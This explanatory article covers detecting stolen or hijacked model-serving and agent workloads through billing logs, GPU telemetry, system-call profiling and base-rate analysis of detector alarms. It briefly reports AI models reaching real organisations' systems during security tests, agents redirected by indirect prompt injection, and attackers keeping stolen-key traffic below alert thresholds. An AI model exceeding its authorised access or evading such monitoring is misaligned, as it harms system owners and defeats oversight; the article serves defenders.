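# Detecting stolen or hijacked model-serving and agent workloads on shared compute

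## What a hijacked AI workload is and what an operator can see of it

A hijacked AI workload is an AI model, or software built around one, that runs on computers, accounts or tools without their owners' authorisation. This resembles cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. In both cases, the victim pays for the computing and the intruder keeps what it produces. In February 2026, a team of three developers in Mexico who usually spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models found charges of $82,314.44 for 48 hours of use. One of them described the charges on Reddit and blamed a stolen key, according to *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* (Tom's Hardware) and *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* (Maruccia).

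### Four forms of misuse

Model serving means running a trained model to answer requests. The server splits the incoming text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes its reply one token at a time. Engineers call this inference, to distinguish it from training, which sets the model's internal numbers, or weights. A company can serve a model on its own machines or buy access to a hosted model from a provider that bills by the token. With every request, the customer's programs send an API key, a string of characters that identifies them to the provider. An agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions for tools to carry out. For example, the model requests a file, and a tool fetches it and returns the contents to the model, which then chooses the next action.

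Anyone with a company's API key or cloud login can use a hosted model as though they were the company. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describe services that pool stolen access and resell it to subscribers. The calls on one stolen key may therefore come from many people at once.

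An outsider needs no key to use a model server that its owner has put on the internet without a login. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* lists the usual mistakes, including open installations of Ollama (a program for running downloadable models on one's own machine), company chatbots with no limit on requests, and open servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects models to files, databases and other tools. In the Ollama case, the owner gets no per-token bill but loses computing time and electricity, which are easier to overlook. Sysdig, the cloud security firm that says it coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024, applies it to both stolen credentials and exposed servers.

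An intruder who has broken into a victim's cloud can also install a model or an agent there. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google's analysts suspect a China-linked espionage group of doing this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. No commercial AI provider handled the prompts, so detection depended mostly on the victim's own security controls.

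Finally, an agent that its owner installed and approved can still take unauthorised actions. An attacker may redirect it by planting instructions in a web page or document that it reads (indirect prompt injection). It may also exceed its authority without an attacker. In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed.

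One intrusion can take several of these forms. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* describes an April case in which the intruder entered a company's cloud with a leaked access token, installed containers that ran agent software, and then asked the cloud provider for a larger allowance of high-performance hardware. Attackers' motives also vary. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* explains that the security firm CrowdStrike reserves the name "cost harvesting" for running a model chiefly to inflate the victim's bill.

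### Shared machines, and who can look at what

On shared compute, a cloud provider owns the machines and rents parts of them to several tenants, who run their work side by side. A tenant may rent a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, or may run containers, which package a program with its files but share one operating system with other containers on the same machine. The tenant manages all this through a cloud account, which holds identities for staff and programs, the permissions of each identity, quotas on how much the tenant may rent, and the bill.

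Graphics processors, or GPUs, do most of the arithmetic in AI work. An operator can give a whole GPU to one job, divide it into partitions, or let several jobs take turns on it. When jobs share a GPU, a reading of its total power or temperature combines the effects of all of them. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) avoided interference from co-tenants by reserving a GPU for one job at a time, which is sensible in a laboratory but too expensive for some operators. Servers for hosted models mix the work even more thoroughly, commonly combining requests from different customers into one batch to use the hardware efficiently. A reading from the GPU then can't be attributed to a single customer's key.

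The model provider can see the key, size and origin of each request and, subject to its privacy terms, the text, but it does not know whom the customer meant to have the key. The cloud provider can see changes to accounts, requests for quota and the traffic in and out of a tenant's machines, but it does not ordinarily look inside the machines. The customer can look inside, and only the customer knows which projects it has approved. Even so, Channel Insider suggests that firms which manage cloud services for others may spot odd containers and rising costs before the customer does.

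The measurements an operator can trust also depend on what the intruder controls. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which studies people who hide model training, distinguishes cloud tenants from hardware owners. A tenant controls the software it runs but not the host operating system or the hardware, so it cannot easily tamper with readings taken at those levels. An owner controls everything and could falsify the readings. A hijacker usually starts with a tenant's access at most. However, some providers give a tenant's virtual machine a whole GPU and have the tenant run the driver that reads it, so an intruder with administrator rights on that machine controls the software that takes the readings.

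### Telemetry from the outside in

Telemetry means the measurements and logs that a system produces while it runs. The table starts with records an accountant could read and ends with measurements taken at the power cable.

| Layer | What it reveals | What it hides | Who holds it | Customer content exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and API logs | Spending; number of calls; the key and model used | The person behind the key | Model or cloud provider; the customer sees a part | None in bills; full text if someone has turned on prompt logging |
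| Identity and account-administration logs | Logins, new keys and accounts, services switched on, quota requests | Whether a valid login belongs to the right person | Cloud provider and customer | Little: names, addresses, times |
| Network flows | Which machines connected, when, and how many bytes passed | The content of encrypted traffic, and its purpose | Cloud provider and customer | Little: destinations and volumes |
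| Processes and system calls | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Use of a stolen key from somebody else's machine | Whoever runs the operating system, often the customer | Moderate: file names and commands, sometimes with passwords in them |
| GPU counters | Load, memory use, power and temperature, hence the rough type of work | Who asked, and for what | Whoever runs the GPU driver | None directly |
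| Physical power draw | The rough type of work, measured outside the machine's software | Who asked, and for what | The site's owner, or an auditor with a probe | None directly |

Bills are easy to read but may arrive late. Cloud platforms can warn of unusual spending, but only if the customer has set up alerts, as Allan Juma of the security firm ESET points out in ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*. Small thefts may not noticeably change the total. Help Net Security reports that one group collected keys from public code repositories and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. Crystal Morin of Sysdig says in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that two billion tokens a day may show up as a spike, but modest sustained use may not.

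API logs give more detail, depending on how the customer has configured them. According to AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, the account log for Bedrock, Amazon's hosted-model service, records calls to a model as read-only events, so an analyst who filters for changes to the account will miss them. Prompts and replies go in a separate log that somebody must switch on, and AWS observes that intruders seldom switch it on in accounts where the owner had no AI applications running.

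An attacker's preparations can show up in administration logs. In several incidents that Mandiant investigated, intruders turned on AI services that had been off, so its advice to defenders begins with monitoring changes to AI accounts and services. AWS also logs requests for more quota. Login records can reveal a thief when one account logs in from places that make no sense for the business. But as Ticong notes, valid credentials can make an attacker's activity look legitimate, and a thief who logs in from a plausible place leaves a record much like an employee's.

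A network flow record lists the two ends of a connection, the time and the volume of data. It helps most when a machine connects to somewhere it has no reason to go. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign, traced by Mandiant, in which the attacker ran agents from inside a victim's cloud, so the traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate.

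Inside the machine, an operator can record system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. On Linux, operators usually do this with eBPF, which runs small verified programs within the operating system's core. These records help detect software that an intruder has installed. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a backdoor in a container that queried a language model and then executed commands locally, and both steps involve system calls. The records won't show a thief who uses a stolen key from their own laptop, because the thief starts no process on the victim's machines.

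GPU counters come from NVML, NVIDIA's management library. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second, including utilisation, memory use, power draw and temperature, with no measurable slowdown and no access to the data or the model. They report that the profiling tool that supplies finer measurements adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to a job's running time, which makes it too slow for continuous monitoring.

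An operator can check those counters by measuring the current in the power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work using the current alone. Software on the machine cannot falsify the probe's readings, but it can alter them by changing the work the machine does. Only someone with physical access to the machine can install the probe. Some physical signals can also expose customer content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used such signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks.

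Agents can also leave a log of tool calls, which records the name of each tool, the arguments the agent supplied and the result returned. Whoever runs the agent can keep this log. It comes closer than any layer in the table to showing what the agent was trying to do, but it also exposes a lot of content, because the arguments and results may include customers' files and messages.

### The same computation for a different person

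The lower layers of the table are poor at distinguishing stolen inference from authorised inference because both perform the same computation. The same model processes the same kind of text on the same hardware, so even a perfect reading of the GPU would show only that inference was running. The difference is often who is making the requests and whether they have permission, which an operator has to infer from indirect signs such as an odd location, a new model or a sudden rise in volume.

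High volume is a good sign of theft only where legitimate use is small and steady. The Mexican developers' account ran up about $41,000 a day against its usual $6, which was plainly abnormal. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, lost credits to a stolen key at a comparable rate, about $29,000 a day or $600,000 over three weeks, but did not notice at first. By its own account, its staff were used to huge evaluations and spurious error messages, and the model's developer had given it the credits free, so there was no natural ceiling on spending.

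Software that an intruder installs is somewhat easier to detect, since it can add machines and programs that no approved project explains. Even so, Ticong warns that research institutions already use so much computing that an extra AI workload may go unnoticed. A misused agent presents a different difficulty because the program, account and machine are all legitimate, so the operator has to judge whether a particular action is part of the task the agent was given.

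### How detectors decide, and how to score them

Signature detection flags activity that matches a known pattern of misuse. One such rule, the security company Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, fires when somebody with a long-lived key lists the available models and calls one within 15 minutes. Elastic notes that a developer trying the service for the first time would also set it off. Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a learned baseline of normal behaviour, and Amazon's GuardDuty service uses it to look for abuse of language models. Specification-based detection flags activity that breaks written rules about what a program may do, for instance that a model server may accept requests from the company's own gateway and may never start another program.

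Any of these can miss a hijacking or accuse a legitimate user. Suppose that an operator monitors 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are hijacked, and that a detector produces these invented results:

| | Hijacked | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In an example with 10,000 monitored jobs, 100 are hijacked, and a detector flags 90 of those along with 99 of the 9,900 legitimate jobs. The base rate is the share of all monitored jobs that are hijacked, which is 1 per cent. Recall is the share of hijacked jobs that the detector flags, which is 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate jobs that it flags, which is 1 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged jobs that are hijacked, which is 90 of 189, or about 48 per cent. The same definitions apply to sessions or time windows,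 as long as every measure uses the same unit.

Many papers lead with accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. This measure makes detectors of rare events look better than they are. The detector in the table is right 98.9 per cent of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99 per cent of the time.

Precision also needs careful interpretation because it depends on the mix of jobs as well as on the detector. Rahman and Tajdari report 98.90 per cent recall, a 3.06 per cent false-positive rate and 97.39 per cent precision for a classifier that recognises training runs. More than 60 per cent of the runs in their collection were training runs, so precision would be much lower on a cluster where the target jobs were rare.

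## Theory: why rare hijackings make most alarms false

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows exactly how precision depends on the base rate. Call the base rate p, the recall R and the false-positive rate F. If an operator monitors N units, the detector correctly flags pRN of them and wrongly flags (1 − p)FN. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels, which leaves:

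precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Once F is larger than about p, false alarms outnumber true ones even if the detector catches every hijacking.

### An example with 10,000 GPUs

In a hypothetical example, a cloud operator has 10,000 GPUs that only serve models. Nobody should be training on them, so a classifier that recognises training can also serve as an intruder alarm. An attacker has taken over 2 of the GPUs and trains on them all day. The operator's classifier has the rates that Rahman and Tajdari published, a recall of 98.9 per cent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent for each 30-second window. All other figures are invented or calculated for this example.

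A day contains 2,880 such windows, so the fleet produces 28.8 million a day. The attacker accounts for 5,760, and the classifier flags about 5,700 of these. It also flags about 881,000 of the 28.79 million legitimate windows. Precision is therefore about 0.64 per cent, or roughly 155 false alerts for every true one.

Raising recall to 100 per cent would increase precision only from 0.64 to 0.65 per cent. To reach 50 per cent precision, the operator would need a false-positive rate near 0.02 per cent, about 155 times lower than the published rate. Even then, the classifier would raise about 5,700 false alerts a day.

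The alerts do carry information. Before the classifier runs, the chance that a window is hijacked is 1 in 5,000. A flag raises that chance to about 1 in 156, and no flag lowers it to about 1 in 440,000. The evidence is strong, but the starting probability is so low that a flagged window is still almost certainly legitimate.

### Axelsson's limit of one in 100,000

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applied this reasoning to software that looks for break-ins in a computer's logs. Its first example is a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

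He then imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably had other duties too. He assumed the site would write 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) and face two attempted intrusions each day. From an earlier study of attacks on Sun computers, he estimated that each intrusion would leave traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 intrusive records in a million, or 0.002 per cent.

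With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66 per cent of this site's alarms would be genuine. With 70 per cent recall, which Axelsson thought more realistic, about 58 per cent would be. He considered 1 in 100,000 the highest false-positive rate a useful detector could have. At 1 in 1,000, the officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them any more.

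In the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson had to guess how many false alarms people would tolerate. He wrote that he knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on research in places such as power stations and paper mills. It suggested that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false.

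The two versions differ on whether any detector could meet the limit. In 1999 Axelsson doubted that even detectors built on fixed rules could meet it while catching at least half of intrusions. By 2000 he had compared the limit with published test results. The anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, but the best signature detector in a trial for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close. He could not check that trial's data because US export restrictions prevented him from getting them.

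Axelsson's choice of unit is the part of his argument most open to objection. He treated every ten records as one "event", giving 100,000 events a day, and admitted that he had "somewhat skirted the issue". A real detector may make far fewer decisions, for instance if it examines only logins, and can then tolerate a higher false-positive rate per decision. Axelsson also conceded that someone using a stolen identity could leave traces in many more than ten records. This matters for stolen AI keys, because a thief may make thousands of calls with one.

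Counting in larger units does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose that Axelsson's site has 24 users, that the two intrusions hit two different accounts, and that the officer now counts user-days. The base rate rises to 2 in 24. But each user generates about 4,200 events a day, and if any one false alarm is enough to flag the user, a rate of 1 in 100,000 per event becomes about 4 per cent per user-day. Precision is then about 61 per cent, almost the same as before. Counting user-days helps only if the detector evaluates the whole day's evidence together, for example by comparing the user's total activity with previous days.

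Specialists still commit the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they later traced to the base rate. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), two decades after Axelsson, researchers still have no clear idea what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

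### Windows, jobs, sessions and accounts

The same choice arises in the GPU fleet. Suppose the fleet serves 200 customer accounts with 50 GPUs each, and both hijacked GPUs belong to one account. Each legitimate job uses one GPU for an hour, while the attacker runs one day-long job on each hijacked GPU. People and programs log in to the accounts 4,000 times a day in total, and one of those sessions is the attacker's.

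| Unit | Total in a day | Hijacked | Base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30-second window | 28,800,000 | 5,760 | 0.02% |
| Job | 239,954 | 2 | 0.0008% |
| Login session | 4,000 | 1 | 0.025% |
| Account | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

The same intrusion thus has base rates that differ by a factor of 600. Rahman and Tajdari measured their error rates on windows, so those rates don't apply to accounts. If they did, precision would be about 14 per cent instead of 0.64 per cent. An account with 50 GPUs produces 144,000 windows a day, so a rule that flags an account whenever one window looks like training would flag almost every customer. An operator who wants to judge accounts has to measure the detector's errors on accounts.

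The best unit for reporting is usually the case an analyst investigates. Combining the 5,700 alerts from the attacker's two GPUs into one case makes the analyst's workload easier to understand and keeps one long hijacking from looking like thousands of successful detections.

### Waiting for repeated alerts

One remedy is to act only when the classifier flags three windows in a row. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of three in a row on a legitimate GPU would be 0.0306³, or about 0.003 per cent. The fleet has 9.6 million separate groups of three windows a day, so false alarms would fall to about 275 a day, against about 1,860 true ones, and precision would reach 87 per cent.

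But a classifier's mistakes about the same job are not independent. It usually misreads a legitimate job because the job resembles training in some way, and the job will still resemble training 30 seconds later. When Rahman and Tajdari tried a simpler test, based on how much arithmetic a program does for each byte it fetches from memory, 101 of 286 configurations that did no training fell within the range typical of training. Repeating the test on those configurations would give the same result. They also kept all windows from one run together when they split their data into training and test sets, so that the classifier could not score well by recognising a run it had already seen.

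The table shows how quickly the benefit disappears. The first column is the assumed probability that the classifier misclassifies a window after misclassifying the previous one.

| Chance that the next window is misread too | False-positive rate for three in a row | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.06% (independent) | 0.003% | 275 | 87% |
| 50% | 0.77% | 73,000 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 238,000 | 0.8% |
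| 100% | 3.06% | 294,000 | 0.6% |

In the last row, the classifier misreads about 306 legitimate GPUs all day because their jobs always resemble training. Waiting for three windows, or even three hundred, clears none of them, since repetition only filters out brief disturbances such as a momentary spike in power.

An analyst can, however, deal with many persistent mistakes at once. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux* argues that researchers should study false positives as closely as true positives. If the 306 GPUs are running a dozen kinds of job, the operator can examine a dozen jobs and either retrain the classifier or exempt those jobs. Exemptions are risky because the detector will also ignore an intruder who works inside an exempt job.

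### Adding a second signal

Different kinds of evidence help more than repeated readings of the same kind. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In that form, Bayes' theorem becomes a multiplication:

odds after the alert = odds before × R / F

The likelihood ratio, R/F, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a hijacked unit than a legitimate one. For the GPU classifier it is 0.989 / 0.0306, or about 32. The odds that a window is hijacked start at 1 to 4,999, and a GPU alert raises them to about 1 to 155, a probability of 0.64 per cent, as before.

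Now suppose the operator also has an alert for large network transfers to unfamiliar destinations. It fires for 50 per cent of hijacked windows and 0.05 per cent of legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If the two signals are independent and both fire, the operator multiplies the previous odds by 1,000 to get about 6.5 to 1, a probability of 87 per cent.

The network alert provides most of this evidence. Alone, it would raise the probability from 0.02 to about 17 per cent. But it misses half of the hijacked windows, so an operator who requires both alerts catches only about 49 per cent of them.

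Independence here means that, among legitimate windows, those the GPU classifier misreads are no more likely than the rest to set off the network alert, and that, among hijacked windows, one alert does not change the chance of the other. A legitimate job could easily break this condition. A customer's large overnight batch job might work the GPU as hard as training does and also send its results to a new storage site. If the network alert fires for 2 per cent of the legitimate windows that the GPU classifier has flagged, its likelihood ratio among flagged windows is 0.50 / 0.02, or 25, and both alerts together give a probability of hijacking of only about 14 per cent.

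In the extreme case, the second detector fires whenever the first does, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no information. GPU power draw and GPU utilisation come close to this, since both rise when the chip works harder. The operator therefore has to estimate the second detector's ratio on cases the first has flagged, which requires examples of legitimate jobs that look suspicious.

An operator can also act when either detector fires. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared this rule with requiring both alarms. They assumed two independent, equally good detectors and a missed intrusion that cost 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. Requiring both alarms was best when fewer than about 1 in 400,000 sessions were intrusions. Above that rate, responding to either alarm was cheaper, until intrusions became so common that it was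 better to treat every session as one.

### What the area under the ROC curve hides

Most detectors give each case a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

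This measure does not depend on the base rate. The area also gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100 per cent, but the GPU operator can use only rates below about 0.02 per cent. That range is one five-thousandth of the horizontal axis, so the detector's performance there can change the area by at most 0.0002.

Two hypothetical detectors show how the area under the ROC curve can mislead. Detector A finds no hijackings until its false-positive rate reaches 1 per cent, and then it finds them all. Its area is 0.99, but its precision on the GPU fleet cannot exceed 2 per cent. Detector B finds 90 per cent of hijackings with no false alarms and does no better than chance on the rest. Its area is 0.95, so ranking by area would put it second even though it is far more useful.

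Axelsson had to cut off the horizontal axis of his ROC plots at 5 per cent, and in one case at 0.01 per cent, to make the important region visible. Ulvila and Gaffney reject the area under the ROC curve as a measure of a detector's worth, which also depends on the base rate and on how serious its mistakes are. Recent tests of agent detectors have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) describe a detector with an area of 0.879 but a precision of 7.6 per cent when 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked.

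### Setting the threshold

An operator can start from the number of cases that staff can examine. Suppose the fleet's one analyst can investigate 20 GPUs a day. The operator gives each of the 10,000 GPUs a daily score, ranks them and sends the analyst the top 20. If both hijacked GPUs are among them, the other 18 are false alarms, so the false-positive rate is about 0.18 per cent per GPU-day and precision is 10 per cent. If only one is in the top 20, precision is 5 per cent. The operator can run harmless test jobs that imitate the attacker and see how high they rank to learn which outcome is more likely.

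Whether 20 is the right number depends on the cost of a missed case as well as on capacity. Ulvila and Gaffney compare the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion with the cost of responding to a false alarm. If the first is C times the second, responding has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of an intrusion is greater than 1 / (1 + C).

Suppose that examining a GPU costs $25 of an analyst's time and that a GPU rents for $3 an hour. Missing a hijacked GPU for a day loses $72 in rent, so C is about 3, and the operator should investigate only when the probability of a hijacking is above about 26 per cent. If the attacker could also steal customer data, and the expected loss were $12,500, C would be 500 and the threshold would fall to about 0.2 per cent. The same detector on the same fleet therefore needs a very different threshold depending on what the intruder can reach.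 Both costs must be calculated for the same unit as the alerts. If each alert covers a 30-second window, for example, the stolen GPU time is worth less than three cents, which is less than an analyst's review would cost.

Ulvila and Gaffney applied their method to figures modelled on the DARPA trial, in which 43 of 660,000 network sessions in a day were intrusions. With C at 500, one detector's lowest-cost setting had a recall of 72 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.015 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, its precision would be about 24 per cent, or about three false alarms for every true one.

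Operators can make this kind of adjustment to Rahman and Tajdari's classifier because it outputs a probability that a workload is training, and they can move the threshold without retraining the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari expect that a cloud provider would set the threshold high to avoid accusing customers, while a regulator looking for secret training would set it low. For malicious commands, *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* likewise prefers extra false alarms to missed attacks, as the regulator would, provided that analysts are available to sift them, which they would not be at 881,000 alerts a day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond.

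### When the base rate is unknown

Every precision figure for the GPU fleet depends on the assumption that exactly two GPUs are hijacked. A real operator doesn't know this number and uses the detector to find it out. The next table uses the same two detectors and changes only the number of hijacked GPUs.

| Hijacked GPUs out of 10,000 | Precision of the GPU alert | Precision when both independent signals fire |
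|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1, on one day in ten | 0.03% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.64% | 87% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 25% | 99.7% |

The encouraging 87 per cent falls to 24 per cent if intrusions are 20 times rarer. Axelsson called his base rate subjective and asked for measurements to replace it. Because the rate is uncertain, Abbasi and colleagues report results for several assumed rates, from 1 to 10 per cent of sessions. Even the lowest of these is 50 times the rate in the GPU example.

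The false-positive rate is uncertain too. NIST (2003), the US standards institute, warned that a detector's rate may differ on every network, because there is no standard network. The rate in the GPU example is uncertain for this reason, since Rahman and Tajdari did not test servers that handle many users at once, which would be the fleet's main work. A fleet's rate is also an average over its jobs, so it changes with the mix. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of windows from chat services and 30 per cent from image processing, a fleet with 7 per cent image processing has a rate of about 3 per cent. Doubling the share of image processing raises the rate to about 5 per cent, even if the classifier and the number of intruders stay the same.

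The number of alerts is not enough to work out the base rate, because an operator is unlikely to know the false-positive rate precisely enough. With two hijacked GPUs and a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, the classifier flags 3.079 per cent of all windows. It would flag just as many with no hijacked GPUs if the false-positive rate were 3.079 per cent, so telling the two cases apart would require knowing that rate to within two hundredths of a percentage point.

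Random inspections avoid that problem but take a lot of work. If the operator thoroughly examined 500 GPUs chosen at random, there would be a 90 per cent chance that neither of the two hijacked GPUs was among them. Investigating a random sample of alerts is more efficient and measures precision directly. However, about one in seven samples of 300 alerts would contain no true alert, and investigating more alerts would not reveal the hijackings that the detector had missed.

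## Theory: which ideas from host intrusion detection carry over

A detector can keep its false-positive rate low only if legitimate activity is regular enough to describe in advance. Researchers in host intrusion detection look for break-ins using records made on the attacked computer (the host). Since the 1980s, they have tried describing the usual behavior of users or programs, writing rules, and tracing chains of cause and effect. They had in mind Unix machines with people logged in at terminals. Model servers and agents also run on hosts, so the same methods can at least be tried on them, although a thief who uses a stolen key through a hosted API never touches the victim's host.

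### The habits of users

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) starts from the hypothesis that people who exploit a weakness in a system will use the system abnormally. Its detector takes in audit records, each of which lists who acted, what they did and to what, whether it failed, how much of each resource it used and when it happened. The detector uses these records to build a profile, a statistical description of how a given user normally uses a given file, program or device.

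Denning proposed several tests for comparing new activity with a profile. The simplest uses a fixed limit, such as a number of failed passwords within a few minutes. Another flags any observation more than d standard deviations from the mean of past observations. By Chebyshev's inequality, whatever the distribution, at most 1/d² of observations fall that far out (6.25 per cent for d = 4).

That guarantee still allows many false alarms. If a company with 1,000 API keys counts the requests on each key every hour, it makes 24,000 counts a day. At d = 4, Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 1,500 false alarms a day. If the counts followed a bell curve, there would be one or two. The number for real AI use is probably somewhere in between, because a developer who starts a large batch job can multiply a key's traffic within minutes.

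Suppose one key averages 400 requests an hour with a standard deviation of 50, and the detector flags any hour below 200 or above 600. A thief who adds 100 requests an hour will usually stay under the limit. Over a day, the theft adds 2,400 requests to an expected 9,600. If the hours varied independently, the daily total would have a standard deviation of about 245, and the theft would put it almost ten standard deviations above the mean. Busy hours tend to cluster, which makes the real margin smaller, but a daily profile can still detect a theft that an hourly one misses.

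Denning also suggested looking at several measures together. If a key is normally used to turn long documents into short summaries, a switch to short questions with long replies would look odd, even if the number of requests stayed the same.

Denning's method transfers more directly to stolen keys than any other older method. She explicitly had in mind impostors who log in with someone else's password, perhaps at a different time or from a different place. A hosted model's API log has much the same fields as her audit record, with the key as the user and the model as the object. The method doesn't require access to a host, but it does require the key's owner to have steady habits. METR's staff, for example, ran such large evaluations that a profile of their spending would have had a very wide normal range.

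An operator can profile a model server's callers in the same way. Profiles of agents are less useful, since an agent may repair a program on Monday and analyse sales figures on Tuesday, using different commands, files and websites each day. The operator could keep a separate profile for each type of task, but would need enough past examples of each. Any profile that keeps updating itself may also gradually come to treat a long-running theft as normal.

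### The habits of programs

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues profiled programs instead of people. They chose programs that run with full administrator rights, because the behaviour of these programs is limited and stable. They recorded only the order of each program's system calls, not their timing or arguments, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening a password file.

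The method is easiest to follow on a short trace. The one below is invented and simplified. It shows the part of a model server that deals with callers while it handles one request with a two-token reply:

accept, read, send, receive, write, receive, write, close

The server accepts a connection, reads the request and sends the text to the process that runs the model. It then receives each token and writes it to the caller, and finally it closes the connection. Sliding a window three calls wide along the trace gives six overlapping sequences:

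1. accept, read, send
2. read, send, receive
3. send, receive, write
4. receive, write, receive
5. write, receive, write
6. receive, write, close

Forrest and colleagues did not store whole sequences. For each call, they stored which calls had followed it one place later, two places later and so on, up to the width of the window. The database of normal behaviour for this trace is therefore:

| Call | One place later | Two places later |
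|---|---|---|
| accept | read | send |
| read | send | receive |
| send | receive | write |
| receive | write | receive, close |
| write | receive, close | write |

Now suppose an intruder sends a request that makes the server start a new process (a fork) and then answer normally:

accept, read, fork, send, receive, write, close

This trace contains 11 pairs of calls that are one or two places apart. Five of them are missing from the database:

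- read is followed by fork one place later
- fork is followed by send one place later
- accept is followed by fork two places later
- read is followed by send two places later
- fork is followed by receive two places later

The mismatch rate is 5 out of 11, or 45 per cent. A version that stored whole sequences would find three out of five unfamiliar.

A reply of three tokens or three thousand produces no mismatches, because it only repeats pairs already in the database. This keeps false alarms down, but it also makes a stranger's request look exactly like an employee's.

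The score depends heavily on the length of the trace used to calculate it. If the intruder's request is one of 1,000, and the database also covers the ordinary step from one request to the next, the five mismatches are spread over almost 16,000 pairs and the rate falls to 0.03 per cent. Forrest and colleagues found that most of the attacks they studied were similarly brief, and acknowledged that a continuous monitor might need a different measure. One option is to count mismatches within a short stretch of calls.

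The main experiment used sendmail, a program that delivers email. The researchers sent it 112 artificial messages designed to cover its normal variations, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the database needed only about 1,500 entries, and almost all of them appeared within the first 3,000 calls. Other common programs had mismatch rates of about 5 to 32 per cent when compared with this database.

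Attacks produced lower rates. Two attacks on sendmail scored between 1.5 and 4.2 per cent, and a third scored 0.3 per cent. An attack on the printing program lpr, compared with lpr's own database, scored 1.4 per cent. A harmless fault, in which two addresses forwarded mail to each other in a loop, scored 1.8 per cent. Any threshold high enough to exclude the loop would have missed the lpr attack, the 0.3 per cent attack and one run of another.

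The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms in everyday use. Forrest and colleagues added each new pattern to the database until their test messages produced no mismatches, so normal sendmail was bound to score zero. They proposed later testing on a busy mail server.

The method assumes that a program's calls follow a consistent local order in normal use, and that exploiting a weakness produces some unusual short sequences. A model server probably satisfies both assumptions, because it repeats a small set of operations and an intruder who breaks into it will usually want to start another program. However, a busy server handles many requests at once, so their calls are interleaved and the order becomes less consistent unless the monitor can separate them. The database is also specific to a software version and configuration, so an update to the serving software may require a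 new one.

A database of normal behaviour works poorly for agents because they can start almost any program, even though the loop that calls the model may be regular. If an operator adds the normal behaviour of shells, compilers and package installers to the database, little will remain unfamiliar. Forrest and colleagues described the extreme case, in which every possible sequence counts as normal and the detector can never find an anomaly.

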